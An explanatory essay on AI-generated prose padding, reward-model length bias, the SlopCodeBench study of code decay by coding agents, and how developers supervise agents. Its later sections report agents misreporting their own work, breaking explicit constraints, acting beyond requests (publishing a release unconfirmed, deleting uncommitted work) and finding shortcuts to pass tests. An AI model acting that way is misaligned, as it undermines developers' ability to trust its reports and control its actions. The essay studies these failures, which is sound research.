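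One possible reason is that models don't recognise these faults. Shaib and colleagues gave GPT-5 the full guide their editors had used, and at most 16% of the text it highlighted matched what the editors had marked. GPT-5 also disagreed with the editors about which texts were slop, but this is weak evidence because the editors disagreed with one another just as much.

### One notice, three versions

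Suppose the lending library extends its loans from three weeks to four and asks a model to write a notice for members:

> In today's fast-paced world, finding time to read can be a challenge. That's why we're thrilled to announce a pivotal change to our loan policy. It's not just about more time, it's about more freedom. From 1 March, members can keep books for four weeks instead of three, fostering a deeper connection with the stories they love. This change underscores our commitment to every reader.

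The librarian dislikes this and adds a rule that bans "fast-paced", "thrilled", "pivotal", "fostering", "underscores" and sentences of the form "it's not just X, it's Y". The model obeys:

> Finding time to read can be hard, so from 1 March members can keep books for four weeks instead of three.

A program would find no violations, but the notice is hardly better. It is four words shorter, and a near-synonym replaces each banned expression. The librarian could ban those too, but would probably get more near-synonyms.

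The fault is that only one sentence tells members anything, and half of that sentence is decoration. A limit of 30 words would help more than the banned list, but a model could meet it by keeping the announcement and the commitment and dropping the comparison with the old loan period. A good version might be:

> From 1 March you can keep books for four weeks instead of three. The new period also applies to books you already have at home.

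The second sentence answers a question that most members with a book at home will ask. No rule about wording would have produced it, because writing it requires thinking about what members need to know. It also requires a fact that the librarian may not have given the model. If the fact was missing, a good writer would have asked for it, and the failure falls under premise 1.

### How training makes answers long

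Models pad their writing partly because of how companies train them. After a model has learned from a large body of text, people compare pairs of its answers and choose the better answer in each. The company trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices. The language model then writes many answers and learns to write more like the ones the reward model scores highly.

If people choose the longer answer somewhat more often, perhaps because it looks more thorough, the reward model can learn to score longer answers higher. The language model then learns to write more, whether or not the extra text is useful.

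The early evidence dates from 2024. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) recounts that Singhal and colleagues reproduced most of the improvement from preference training with a reward that depended only on length. Dubois and colleagues then corrected an automatic ranking of chatbots for answer length, which raised its correlation with a ranking based on people's votes from 0.94 to 0.98.

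*MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that its reward models still favoured longer answers regardless of the quality of the reasoning. Corrections made before training often failed once training began, so the developers monitored length throughout and recalibrated the reward model when answers started to grow. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) shows that preference training can avoid longer answers. A standard method doubled the average answer of one model, Qwen3-8B, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens (pieces of words). With a reward that took account of length, the average stayed at 1,178 tokens, while the model's score on a test of chat quality rose from 77.2 to 92.8.

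Penalising length can cause other faults, though. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with this reward:

reward = reward model's score − λ × (tokens / 100)

With λ = 8, an answer loses eight points for every additional 100 tokens. Compared with training without the penalty, the average answer fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model also stated its answers more confidently, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Lamparth and colleagues point out that a length penalty discourages hedging, because hedges add words, and that reward models tend to score confident answers higher. As with the library notice, some of the words removed were needed, but here the result was more serious.

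Training can also produce stock phrases. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models increasingly used goblins and gremlins in metaphors. OpenAI had trained a "Nerdy" personality with a reward for playful style, and that reward usually gave higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The habit then spread to answers without the personality, probably in part because OpenAI reused the model's own outputs as training data.

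When the goblins appeared in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, the company added an instruction against them to the agent's standing prompt as a stopgap. To remove the cause, it dropped the reward and filtered the training data.

### Imitating a writer from a prompt or from training

A user can give the model samples of a style instead of describing it. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) tested this with writing by more than 400 ordinary people. Given a few samples, models imitated a person's style reasonably well in news and email, but badly in blogs and forums, where the writing is less formal.

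The most informative experiment compared giving a model samples of a writer's work in a prompt with training it on that writer's work. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, chose 50 well-known authors and had writers from leading creative-writing programmes imitate each one in up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same prompt as the writers, with 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what the passage should contain. For 30 of the authors, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the author's complete works, leaving out the passages that the writers and models had to imitate.

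The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared pairs of excerpts, one by a person and one by a model, without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work. The table shows how often readers chose the model's excerpt.

| Readers and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers: which is better written? | 27% | 58% |
| Trained writers: which is closer to the author's style? | 29% | 74% |
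| General readers: which is better written? | 57% | 70% |
| General readers: which is closer to the author's style? | 51% | 80% |

The paper mainly reports odds ratios, which look more dramatic. Each comparison counts as a win for one excerpt and a loss for the other, so if p is the share of choices that went to the model,

odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

The odds ratio of 8.16 for trained writers' judgements of style therefore corresponds to 74%, not eight wins in nine. The column for prompted models comes from applying this formula to the published odds ratios. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports somewhat different figures for the trained writers but the same reversal. The writers chose the model in 17% of cases with prompting and 62% after fine-tuning.

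The writers worked from the same page of guidance as the prompted models, and their peers clearly preferred the writers' work. The prompt was therefore good enough for people, which makes it hard to blame the result on missing instructions. The writers also had years of reading and practice. Fine-tuning seems to have given the model some equivalent, even though the request in the fine-tuning examples was only a sentence and a summary of the content.

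Fine-tuning also gave the model far more of the author's text than 20 excerpts, so part of the gain could come from the extra text rather than from the training itself. But the gain was no larger for authors with more text to train on, which counts against this explanation. The prompted models were the leading ones of 2024, and current models may imitate much better from a prompt. The experiment therefore shows that instruction fell short where training succeeded, but not that instruction will necessarily fall short.

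The experiment also suggests why banning phrases achieves so little. An automatic detector flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts as machine-written, compared with 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The more machine-like the detector rated a prompted excerpt, the more trained writers disliked it, but the density of clichés accounted for only 16.4% of that connection.

General readers, however, thought the prompted models wrote better than the human writers did. If a company collects its ratings from readers like these, preference training will push a model towards prose that expert writers reject, and an instruction to write well will have to counteract that training.

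### Where the comparison with code holds

In both prose and code, agents follow rules that a program can check better than rules that take judgement. They can also satisfy a rule without fixing the problem it was meant to prevent. For example, a model might replace "thrilled" with "delighted", or meet a fifty-line limit by splitting a long function in the middle.

Prose is harder than code to improve automatically because it has no tests. An agent that shortens a function can run the tests, however incomplete, to see whether it still works, but an agent that shortens a notice has no similar way to check whether it deleted a sentence that a member needed.

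Bad prose, however, usually does less lasting damage than bad code. People read the library's notice once, and nothing else depends on it, whereas duplicated code can cause bugs for years. Readers also tire of essays that all have the same structure, while maintainers want every function to follow the same conventions. The evidence on imitation and stock phrases is therefore a poor guide to code, where matching the rest of the project is often good.

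Context files are an exception because they are prose that people keep extending. Cai and colleagues found that developers often have an AI draft these files. If nobody cuts the usual padding, the agent rereads it for every task.

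## What happens to the code over many rounds of changes

The third premise is that an agent keeps following its instructions as its own earlier work accumulates. In McMillan's experiment and in MTAC-IFBench, agents complied less as a session went on. A new session starts with fresh instructions, but the agent still has to read and extend the code it wrote last time, good or bad.

### Thirty-six programs that keep growing

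*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built around this situation. It has 36 programming problems, each with three to eight stages called checkpoints, for a total of 196 checkpoints. At the first checkpoint, the agent gets a description of a program and an empty folder. At each later one, it gets a description of new features and the folder as the agent left it. It doesn't get the earlier conversation, so it has to work out from its own code what the program already does.

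In one problem, the program searches source code for patterns. The first version handles only Python files. The second checkpoint adds JavaScript and C++, the third adds patterns that match the structure of code rather than its text, the fourth adds automatic corrections, and the fifth adds three more languages. An agent that scatters Python-specific code through the first version will have to rework it at the second checkpoint and probably again at the fifth, while one that keeps each language's code in one place only has to add code for the new languages.

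The descriptions cover only what a user of the program would see, such as its options and output format, so the agent makes all the design decisions. It never sees the tests, and nobody corrects it. The standard prompt asks only for a complete solution and an up-to-date list of packages.

None of the 15 models completed a single problem. GPT-5.5 did best, with a strict solve rate of 14.8%, passing every test at 29 of the 196 checkpoints. The strict rate includes tests from earlier checkpoints, so an agent that introduces a bug at the second checkpoint and never repairs it fails that checkpoint and every later one. GPT-5.5's solve rate rises to 28.1% if only the tests for each checkpoint's new features count, and to 66.8% if only the core tests count, which cover what the description states or shows.

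Results got worse as the programs grew. The average core solve rate fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end, while the cost per checkpoint more than doubled. Bad code may not be the reason, since later features may be harder and a larger program takes longer to read even if it is well designed. Orlanski and colleagues therefore also measured the code itself.

### How the benchmark measures decay

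Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already very complex. It builds on cyclomatic complexity (CC), the number of independent paths through a function, which is roughly one plus the number of places where the function branches. Each function gets a mass, where SLOC is its number of lines of source code:

mass = CC × √SLOC

The square root makes length count for less than branching. Erosion is then

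erosion = mass of the functions with CC above 10 / mass of all functions

Suppose a program has three functions:

| Function | CC | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 100 | 20 × 10 = 200 |
| B | 5 | 25 | 5 × 5 = 25 |
| C | 4 | 16 | 4 × 4 = 16 |

Only function A has a CC above 10, so erosion is 200/241, or about 0.83.

If the agent splits A into four functions with a CC of about 6 each, no function is above the threshold and erosion drops to zero. As with a limit on function length, the score is the same whether each new function does one clear job or the agent cut A at arbitrary points. Erosion is therefore more useful for comparing large numbers of programs than for judging one, as long as nobody is trying to lower the score.

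The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated:

verbosity = lines flagged or cloned / all lines

A program's verbosity is the fraction of its lines that are flagged or cloned, counting lines that are both only once. A line is flagged if it matches one of 137 patterns, such as a loop that copies a list for no reason, and cloned if it has the same structure as code elsewhere in the program. If a 200-line program has 40 flagged lines and 50 cloned ones, and 20 of these are both, its verbosity is 70/200, or 0.35.

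### Code that got worse in three runs out of four

Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs through a problem, and verbosity rose in 75.5%. The average program went from 3.6 highly complex functions to 23.7, and the cyclomatic complexity of its most complex function rose from 27.5 to 69.0.

One example is Claude Opus 4.7's work on a problem called forge, a command-line tool for managing resources. The program's `main()` function began with 38 lines and a cyclomatic complexity (CC) of 13, and used Python's standard library to read the user's options. Its CC rose at every checkpoint, and after eight checkpoints the function had 240 lines and a CC of 92. The agent had replaced the library with a hand-written loop that had two branches for each of seven options, one for the form `--role admin` and one for `--role=admin`. The two branches were nearly identical for every option, but the agent never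 moved them into a shared function.

Most of the growth in verbosity came from agents repeating existing code. Duplication rose by 96% over a run, while the density of wasteful patterns rose by only 0.3%, so the agents' new lines were about as wasteful as their old ones.

Human-written programs also decay, so Orlanski and colleagues applied the same measures to 473 open-source Python repositories, sampling up to 30 commits from each.

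| | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Rise in erosion per step | 0.026 | 0.005 |
| Rise in verbosity per step | 0.014 | 0.002 |
| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

The evidence that agents' code is more verbose and eroded than human code is convincing. Only 18 of the 473 human repositories were more verbose than the average agent program, and hobby projects had about the same erosion as famous ones, so the size or polish of the human projects probably doesn't explain the difference. It is harder to interpret how much faster the agents' code got worse at each step. For an agent, a step is one checkpoint. For a repository, it is the gap between two sampled commits, which can include months of work if the history is long. This makes the agents' faster decline more striking, but the agents also started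 from nothing, and a few new functions change the score of a small program much more than that of a large one.

The benchmark provides little evidence that erosion itself made the agents' next task harder. Erosion at one checkpoint had almost no correlation with the pass rate at the next (−0.018) and only a weak one with its cost (0.167). The number of lines predicted both better (−0.212 and 0.502). A person would probably still struggle to change a 240-line `main()`.

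### A cleaner start, followed by the same decline

Orlanski and colleagues ran the benchmark again with two other prompts. The "anti-slop" prompt bans functions that do nearly everything and warns against needless checks, trivial wrappers, deep nesting and long chains of conditions. The "plan-first" prompt has the agent plan before coding, write a simple solution, and then clean it up.

| Model | Prompt | Strict solve rate | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
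|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Standard | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 | $0.66 |
| | Anti-slop | 11.2% | 0.42 | 0.31 | $0.73 |
| | Plan-first | 8.2% | 0.55 | 0.40 | $0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 | Standard | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 | $0.72 |
| | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.28 | 0.24 | $0.90 |
| | Plan-first | 9.7% | 0.39 | 0.30 | $0.83 |
| GPT-5.5 | Standard | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 | $1.68 |
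| | Plan-first | 8.2% | 0.29 | 0.25 | $1.61 |

The anti-slop prompt more than halved GPT-5.5's erosion, to well below the human average, and brought its verbosity close to the human level. This is the best evidence so far that instructions against over-engineering work.

The cleaner code passed fewer tests, though. GPT-5.5's strict solve rate fell from 14.8% to 9.2%, or from 29 checkpoints to 18. The size of that drop is uncertain because each prompt was run only once, and a few early mistakes can cause many later checkpoints to fail. On the tests for new features alone, the drop was smaller, from 28.1% to 24.0%. GPT-5.3 Codex's strict solve rate did not fall, and GPT-5.4 did slightly better on the tests for new features. A trade-off between structure and correctness would fit what Dente and colleagues found when they added architectural constraints, but these runs don't establish that it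 always occurs.

For premise 3, the level of erosion matters less than its direction. A simple model is

level after n checkpoints = starting level + n × rate

The prompts lowered the starting level of erosion but had little effect on how fast it increased. If one program starts at 0.49 and another at 0.21, and both gain 0.026 per checkpoint, the average for agents under the standard prompt, the cleaner program reaches 0.49 after about 11 checkpoints. No problem in the benchmark has more than eight, so the cleaner program would stay below 0.49 in all of them, but in a project that adds a feature every week, it would reach that level within three months. Real programs won't follow a straight line, and 0.49 and 0.21 are averages over whole runs rather than starting points, but a lower start only postpones the problem if the rate stays the same.

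Forgetting can't explain the decline, because the agent got the prompt again at every checkpoint. The prompt included a rule against functions that do everything, but the agent's code still drifted towards them.

GPT-5.4 was the exception. With the anti-slop prompt, its code improved between the start and end of a problem, so decline isn't inevitable. One model is limited evidence, though, and the newer GPT-5.5 didn't show the same improvement.

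The same advice may also not suit every model. In a blog post on an earlier version of the benchmark, Orlanski found that Claude Opus 4.6 copied and pasted too much code, while GPT-5.3 Codex built too many layers of abstraction. An instruction to remove duplication might help Opus but make Codex's code worse.

### Newer models write less but still pile it up

Models released since then have made little progress on the strict measure. In November 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the highest strict solve rate on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard, 16.3%, or 32 checkpoints, three more than GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest core solve rate, 74.0%.

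Verbosity has improved much more than erosion. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.16 for verbosity at its highest effort setting, below the human average of 0.19, but its erosion was 0.56. No recent model has come close to the human erosion average of 0.34 in its listed runs. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 0.47, and GPT-6 Sol scored 0.75 or more. The newest models seem to write fewer unnecessary lines but still put too much code into a few large functions.

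Raising Claude Opus 5.5 from medium to extra-high effort reduced its erosion from 0.70 to 0.50, but its strict solve rate fell from 14.3% to 12.8% and its cost per checkpoint rose from $0.99 to $4.17. The leaderboard mixes effort levels and doesn't label the prompts, so small differences between models mean little. It also lists averages over whole runs, which can't show whether newer models decline more slowly.

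Dex Horthy, whose company HumanLayer sells a platform for working with coding agents, ran six of the problems on recent models. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Dex Still Thinks Long-Running Coding Agents Stink*, Fable and Sol each passed 10 of the 30 checkpoints on the strict measure, and two runs of Kimi K3 passed 8 and 7. Horthy cautioned that the sample was too small to rank the models, but every model accumulated defects as the problems went on.

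### The same task on human code and on agent code

SlopCodeBench follows agents over many steps but has no control group. Nobody gave the agents a clean version of the same program at, say, the fifth checkpoint to see whether they would do better. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison over a single step.

They started with issues from SWE-Bench Verified and three similar benchmarks. For each one, they did the following:

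1. They deleted the bodies of certain functions, leaving only the names and inputs.
2. An agent wrote the bodies again from a description. The researchers kept its version only if it passed the tests for existing behaviour and didn't already resolve the issue.
3. An agent then tried to resolve the original issue twice, once in the codebase with the human functions and once in the codebase with the agent's functions.

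The issue, tests and model were the same both times, so the only planned difference was who had written the functions. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of issues resolved when the agent built on agent code instead of human code.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 99 | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
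| SWE-Bench Multilingual | 32 | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 259 | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | 16 | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

Task counts calculated from the published rates show how small some of the changes are. In a set of 32 tasks, a 3.1-point change is one task. The 12.5-point drop on FeatBench is only two tasks. The two larger sets deserve more attention, and on those, agent code did worse in seven of eight comparisons.

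*Do AI Agents Write Less Maintainable Code Than Human Developers?*, an abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, describes the same experiment more strongly. It reports that agent code "consistently" led to more failures, with drops of 1 to 13 points. The full paper reports that agents did worse on agent code more often than not, which fits the table better. Across all models and benchmarks, the two versions led to different outcomes 454 times, and in 64.3% of these cases only the human version led to success. If authorship made no difference, the split should have been about even.

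Conventional measures of complexity and length didn't predict which agent-written functions would cause trouble. The clearest sign in the code was a difference from the human version in how a function checked its input or handled errors. When there was such a difference, the odds that only the human version led to success were 1.83 times as high.

In the library example, suppose the original `due_date` stops with an error when a loan has no date, while an agent's version returns nothing. No test covers the case, so both versions pass. Later, another agent adds reminder emails and assumes that every due date is valid. If a loan has no date, the member now never gets a reminder, whereas the original function would have caused an error that somebody could find.

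Differences like this one account for only part of the gap. In 20.6% of the cases it examined, a language model judged that they had survived the second step and contributed to the failed test. About three-quarters of the failures had no identified cause. Part of the gap may also come from the design of the experiment. The tests for the later issue came from projects that contained the human functions, so they may check for a particular error that only the human version raises. An agent's function could then fail because it differs from the human one, not because it is hard to change. The models may also have seen the original code in training, which would make that code easier for them to work with.

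Even so, the experiment is close to the test needed for premise 3, and success rates usually fell even though the instructions stayed the same. The models are about a year old and the effect was modest in most cases, but it appeared after the agents had rewritten only a few functions within a human-designed structure.

### Projects that adopted agents

If agents' code decays this quickly, real projects that use agents should be getting worse. The evidence on that is mixed.

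*Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) compared 74 Java projects that had started using coding agents with 77 similar projects that had not. It counted architectural smells, such as two packages that each depend on the other, for six months before and after adoption. It then compared how the counts changed in the two groups over the same months, which removes trends that affected both.

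The number of smells was essentially unchanged (+1.1%), while the code grew 12.8% more than in the other projects. Smells per thousand lines fell by 6.7% only because there were more lines. For example, a project with 100 smells in 50,000 lines has two per thousand. If it grows to 56,400 lines and 101 smells, the figure drops to 1.8, even though nobody has fixed any smells. Larsen and Moghaddam warn that a careless reader could conclude from such a figure that AI improves architecture.

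The result is good news for teams that use agents, but it doesn't establish that agents have no effect. The confidence interval for the number of code smells runs from a fall of about 8% to a rise of about 11%. The analysis also left out some of the largest projects because the software ran out of memory. Six months is a short time in the life of an established codebase, and people had settled the structure of these codebases before teams started using agents.

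Larsen and Moghaddam contrast their result with a study by He and colleagues of 806 projects that adopted Cursor, in which warnings from code-checking tools rose by 30% and complexity by 41%. The code grew by 28.6%, so warnings rose only slightly faster than code size, but complexity rose clearly faster. Larsen and Moghaddam suggest that agents may write more tangled code inside each part of a program while respecting the boundaries between parts. They haven't tested this, but it would fit SlopCodeBench, where complexity built up inside individual functions.

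Orlanski and colleagues also compared their human repositories before and after January 2024. In the 321 projects with enough commits in both periods, median erosion rose by 0.014 and median verbosity by 0.002. An agent working alone added about twice as much erosion in one checkpoint. Kraishan found that agents differed more from one another than from people on several measures of quality and maintenance.

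Some industry figures are much worse. *Why Software Factories Fail* (Horthy, 2026), a talk, cites a Faros AI report on 22,000 developers that associates heavy AI use with 57.9% more incidents per month and 242.7% more incidents per pull request. If both figures came from the same totals, the number of pull requests would have fallen by more than half, but the report describes output as rising. The two figures must therefore have been calculated on different bases, and neither shows that agents caused the incidents.

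None of these studies tests autonomous work specifically. A project counts as an adopter if it has a context file or commits that name an agent as co-author, and people may have reviewed and corrected all of the project's code. The mild results could mean that agents' code holds up well, or that people are catching its worst problems.

For three or four months, HumanLayer's team ran agents with light supervision and deliberately left questionable code in place to see whether the agents would recover. The codebase grew to between 30,000 and 40,000 lines. It included a very complicated system for tracking the program's state, in which four processes communicated in several different ways. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that HumanLayer eventually archived the entire codebase.

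Horthy's explanation is that agents imitate what they find in a repository, so each bad pattern makes the next one more likely. Horthy also said in the talk that if a team has stopped reading its code, as HumanLayer did in July 2025, and the agents can't fix a bug, someone has to learn months of unfamiliar code while users wait.

This is one company's story, told by someone who sells tools for keeping engineers involved, and the company's agents were probably much weaker than current ones. The team also chose not to clean up the code, though a company that depended on it might have. Horthy acknowledged that existing benchmarks can't prove the broader claim that agents fail to maintain quality over time.

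Other companies report that they still work this way. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes Codex runs of more than six hours on a single task, often while the staff are asleep. The software company StrongDM forbids its staff to write or review code by hand. It says it got "not very far" until it added tests, and that the agents then found shortcuts to pass them. These accounts are as partial as HumanLayer's, but they make it hard to argue that unattended codebases always collapse.

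### Whether decay matters if agents can start again

The concern with maintainability may be out of date. In *Maintainability in the age of coding agents*, Ayende observes that much of software engineering exists to let human teams build and change a system together. If agents do the maintenance, the code doesn't have to be easy for people to work with. If it becomes too tangled even for agents, they can rewrite it from scratch. At GPT-5.5's prices, building an average SlopCodeBench program through all its checkpoints costs about $8, less than many companies pay for a few minutes of a programmer's time.

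There is good evidence that agents can carry out a large rewrite. In Every's *Senior Engineer Benchmark* (2026), agents had to redesign the part of a real product, Proof, that lets several people edit a document at once. That part had crashed so often that patching was no longer enough. Two senior engineers who did the same job scored 89 and 96. Claude Fable 5 scored 91, compared with 63 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 33.5 for Opus 4.7. This is only one codebase, but a model that can match senior engineers at replacing a failing system makes decay less of a threat than it was a year ago.

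Patel and colleagues measured how well agents could build on code written by agents, and they usually did worse than on human code. This weakens the claim that agents can simply do the maintenance themselves. Complexity scores didn't predict the failures, so code that is bad for human readers may be fine for agents in some respects. But agents, like people, rely on functions behaving as the rest of the program expects.

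Regeneration has a related weakness. That experiment began with a small regeneration, in which an agent rewrote working functions from a description. The new functions passed all the existing tests but differed in details that no test covered, and later work failed more often. A full rewrite gets rid of tangled structure, but it can also change any behaviour that nobody wrote down. In the library, the rewritten program might produce the right dates and still break the script that looks for "Due" on the printed slip.

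SlopCodeBench agents could have rewritten their programs at any checkpoint, since the tests checked only behaviour, but they mostly patched the existing code. The lines they changed fell from 97% of the program's size at early checkpoints to 30% at late ones. This may be because nobody told them to consider a rewrite, and because they had only the latest description, so the old code was their only record of earlier requirements. Many real projects are in the same position after a few years, when the requirements survive only in the code and in the memories of people who may have left.

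Somebody also has to notice that the code needs a rewrite. This was obvious with Proof because users couldn't open their documents, but duplicated date calculations cause no visible failure until one of them is wrong.

Regeneration is therefore a reasonable plan for small programs with few users, or for a component whose behaviour the tests cover thoroughly. For larger systems, the difficulty is again with premise 1, because a team can treat its code as disposable only if it has written down everything the code must do.

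## How much supervision people give and what it changes

Projects that use agents may be doing as well as they are because people catch the worst problems. If so, a team that stops supervising its agents loses that protection. How much it loses depends on which faults supervisors can see, which depends partly on when they look.

### Four levels of supervision

Under the closest supervision, a person approves each command or edit before the agent carries it out. A person can instead agree on a plan with the agent and then leave it to write the code, or read the change once the agent has finished. Under the lightest supervision, a person runs the program and looks only at the results, without reading the code. Developers often combine these levels.

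| Level of supervision | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Harmful commands, unwanted packages, edits to the wrong file | Faults that no single step reveals |
| Agreeing a plan | A misread request, a poor design, facts missing from the task | Careless coding, problems that come up later |
| Reviewing the finished change | Duplicated logic, unclear code, broken conventions | Harm the agent did along the way, effects on code outside the change |
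| Looking only at results | Crashes, wrong output, missing features | Anything that matters only to later maintenance |

Suppose the agent in the library example plans to work out leap years and month lengths inside `due_date`. A developer who sees the plan can reply "use `add_days`", and the agent never writes the sixty lines. A reviewer can raise the same objection later, but only after reading the sixty lines, and may let them through because they work. Someone who approves each edit might accept the function piece by piece because each piece looks reasonable. Someone who checks only the results will see a correct date and miss the problem in the code.

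Closer supervision doesn't always catch more. If the agent changes "Due" to "Return by" on the printed loan slip, the edit looks harmless to any reviewer who doesn't know that the reminder script depends on the word "Due". A librarian who never reads code will notice when the reminders stop, but by then some members will have overdue books.

Agreeing on a plan mainly helps with premise 1, because people often realise what they left out of the instructions when they see what the agent intends to do. A review helps with premise 2 as well, since the reviewer can compare the code with the rules. Only approving each action lets a person stop an irreversible command. It also takes the most attention, and someone who has just approved fifty harmless commands may not read the next one carefully.

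### How experienced developers keep control

For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), Huang, Reyna and colleagues watched 13 developers work with agents for 45 minutes each and then interviewed them. They also surveyed 99 developers they found through AI-related GitHub projects. All the developers had at least three years of professional experience. The title contrasts them with "vibe coders", who trust the agent and don't read its code closely.

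Eleven of the 13 developers were building new features, and all eleven controlled the plan. Eight wrote it themselves, two revised the agent's draft, and one had the agent polish a human-written plan. They then gave the agent a little of the plan at a time. Two plans had more than 70 steps, but the developers never let the agent carry out more than six at once. The median across all participants was 1.8 steps per prompt.

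Nine participants, all working in fields they knew, read every change the agent made. Three others were doing unfamiliar work and didn't necessarily read the code. They monitored the agent's decisions and the program's output, and two of them refused packages that the agent tried to install. The last participant used the agent only to explain how the existing program worked, and wrote the code without it.

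The title is a little too strong, because about a quarter of the observed developers relied mostly on watching the agent and checking results. These developers also knew the least about the task, so those who would have had the most trouble spotting a mistake were the least likely to read the agent's work closely.

Survey respondents said they changed the agent's code about half the time. In their written answers, 28 said agents were good at following well-defined plans and two disagreed. Five thought agents could produce code that needed no checking or changes, and 23 thought they couldn't. Nobody thought agents could replace human decisions.

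The models in this study, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, are more than a year old. Developers may also be more careful when researchers are watching. The survey sought out people interested in AI, so its respondents probably trusted agents more than most developers did. Huang, Reyna and colleagues recorded how people chose to work but didn't measure whether closer supervision led to better code.

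Many participants considered their own expertise essential to using agents well. Anthropic found some support for this in a study of Claude Code sessions, where people with more knowledge of the field succeeded more often, although the gap between intermediate and expert users was modest. On coding tasks, people in other occupations succeeded nearly as often as software engineers. But the study judged success by evidence such as passing tests or committed work, so an expert's objections to a design would hardly affect the result.

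### What developers object to

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied developers' corrections of coding agents. They collected 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026 by developers who had made their logs public. They used GPT-5.4 to search each session for "misalignment", which they define as a breakdown that becomes visible when the developer corrects the agent or pushes back.

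In a second pass, the model discarded nearly half of the candidates because the conversation didn't support them. That left 16,118 episodes, or about 0.8 per session. Human reviewers judged 93% of a sample of 200 to be genuine. An episode can be of more than one kind, so the shares below total more than 100%.

| What the agent did | Example | Share of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | Turned a minimal database change into a full migration | 38.3% |
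| Misread the developer's intent | Built endless scrolling when the developer wanted separate pages | 27.0% |
| Misreported its own work | Claimed an upload had succeeded when it hadn't | 22.6% |
| Wrote faulty code | Broke a feature that used to work | 17.8% |
| Misdiagnosed the problem | Blamed the cache for a fault in one file | 11.6% |
| Went beyond the request | Edited code when the developer had only asked a question | 10.2% |
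| Issued a malformed command | Used the wrong file path | 2.9% |

Both premises fail in these sessions. The model that labelled the episodes attributed about three-quarters of broken constraints to the agent not following an instruction it had clearly received. When agents misread the developer's intent, the developer had left an important gap in the request 44% of the time. The model's labels for causes are less reliable than its labels for kinds of misalignment. The cause labels matched those of human experts 72% of the time, compared with 84% for the kinds of misalignment.

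In the paper, the conversation showed a resolution in only 9.3% of the episodes. Of those episodes, 91.5% ended with the agent fixing the problem after the developer objected, 5.5% with the developer taking over, and 3.0% with the agent correcting itself.

The count includes only episodes in which the developer objected. It leaves out most mistakes that agents found and fixed unprompted, as well as faults that developers repaired themselves without saying so. It therefore doesn't show that agents need a person to find nine out of ten of their mistakes.

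Estimates of how often people have to correct agents depend heavily on the definition. Tang and colleagues cite a study by Baumann and colleagues in which users pushed back in 41% of turns. They took some of their sessions from that study, but their own rate for command-line tools was about one episode for every 20 user messages. Some of the gap is probably because one dispute can last several turns and because Tang and colleagues kept only episodes with clear evidence.

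Most episodes only wasted the developer's effort and reduced their trust. Agents did damage that was hard to reverse in just 11 episodes, usually by going beyond what the developer had authorised. For example, one agent published a release without confirmation, and another deleted uncommitted work. A later review can't prevent this kind of harm. But a developer was present in all of these sessions and may have stopped other mistakes before they did damage, so the low number is weak evidence of what would happen in autonomous runs.

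Episodes per user message fell by about 0.12 between February 2025 and April 2026, based on a straight-line estimate. This is a large improvement compared with the average rates of 0.13 in code editors and 0.05 on the command line, but some of it may have come from the growing share of command-line sessions rather than from better agents.

Faulty code, misdiagnosis and unrequested work became a smaller share of the episodes, while broken constraints and false reports became a larger share. Since the total was falling, these last two problems did not necessarily become more frequent. The rise in the share of false reports was not significant within either editor or command-line sessions, but the rise for broken constraints was significant in both, which is a problem for teams that hope to replace supervision with written rules.

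Correcting an agent once doesn't seem to prevent problems in the next session. A repository's next session had at least one episode 52% of the time if the previous session had one, and 34% of the time if it didn't. This could be because some repositories are harder to work in. But unless someone adds a developer's correction to the context file, the next session starts without it.

### Pull requests that nobody else reads

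Developers don't always have a second person read the finished change. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* examined open-source repositories for AI research and development, with between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. It counted a pull request as reviewed if a person other than its author had formally reviewed it.

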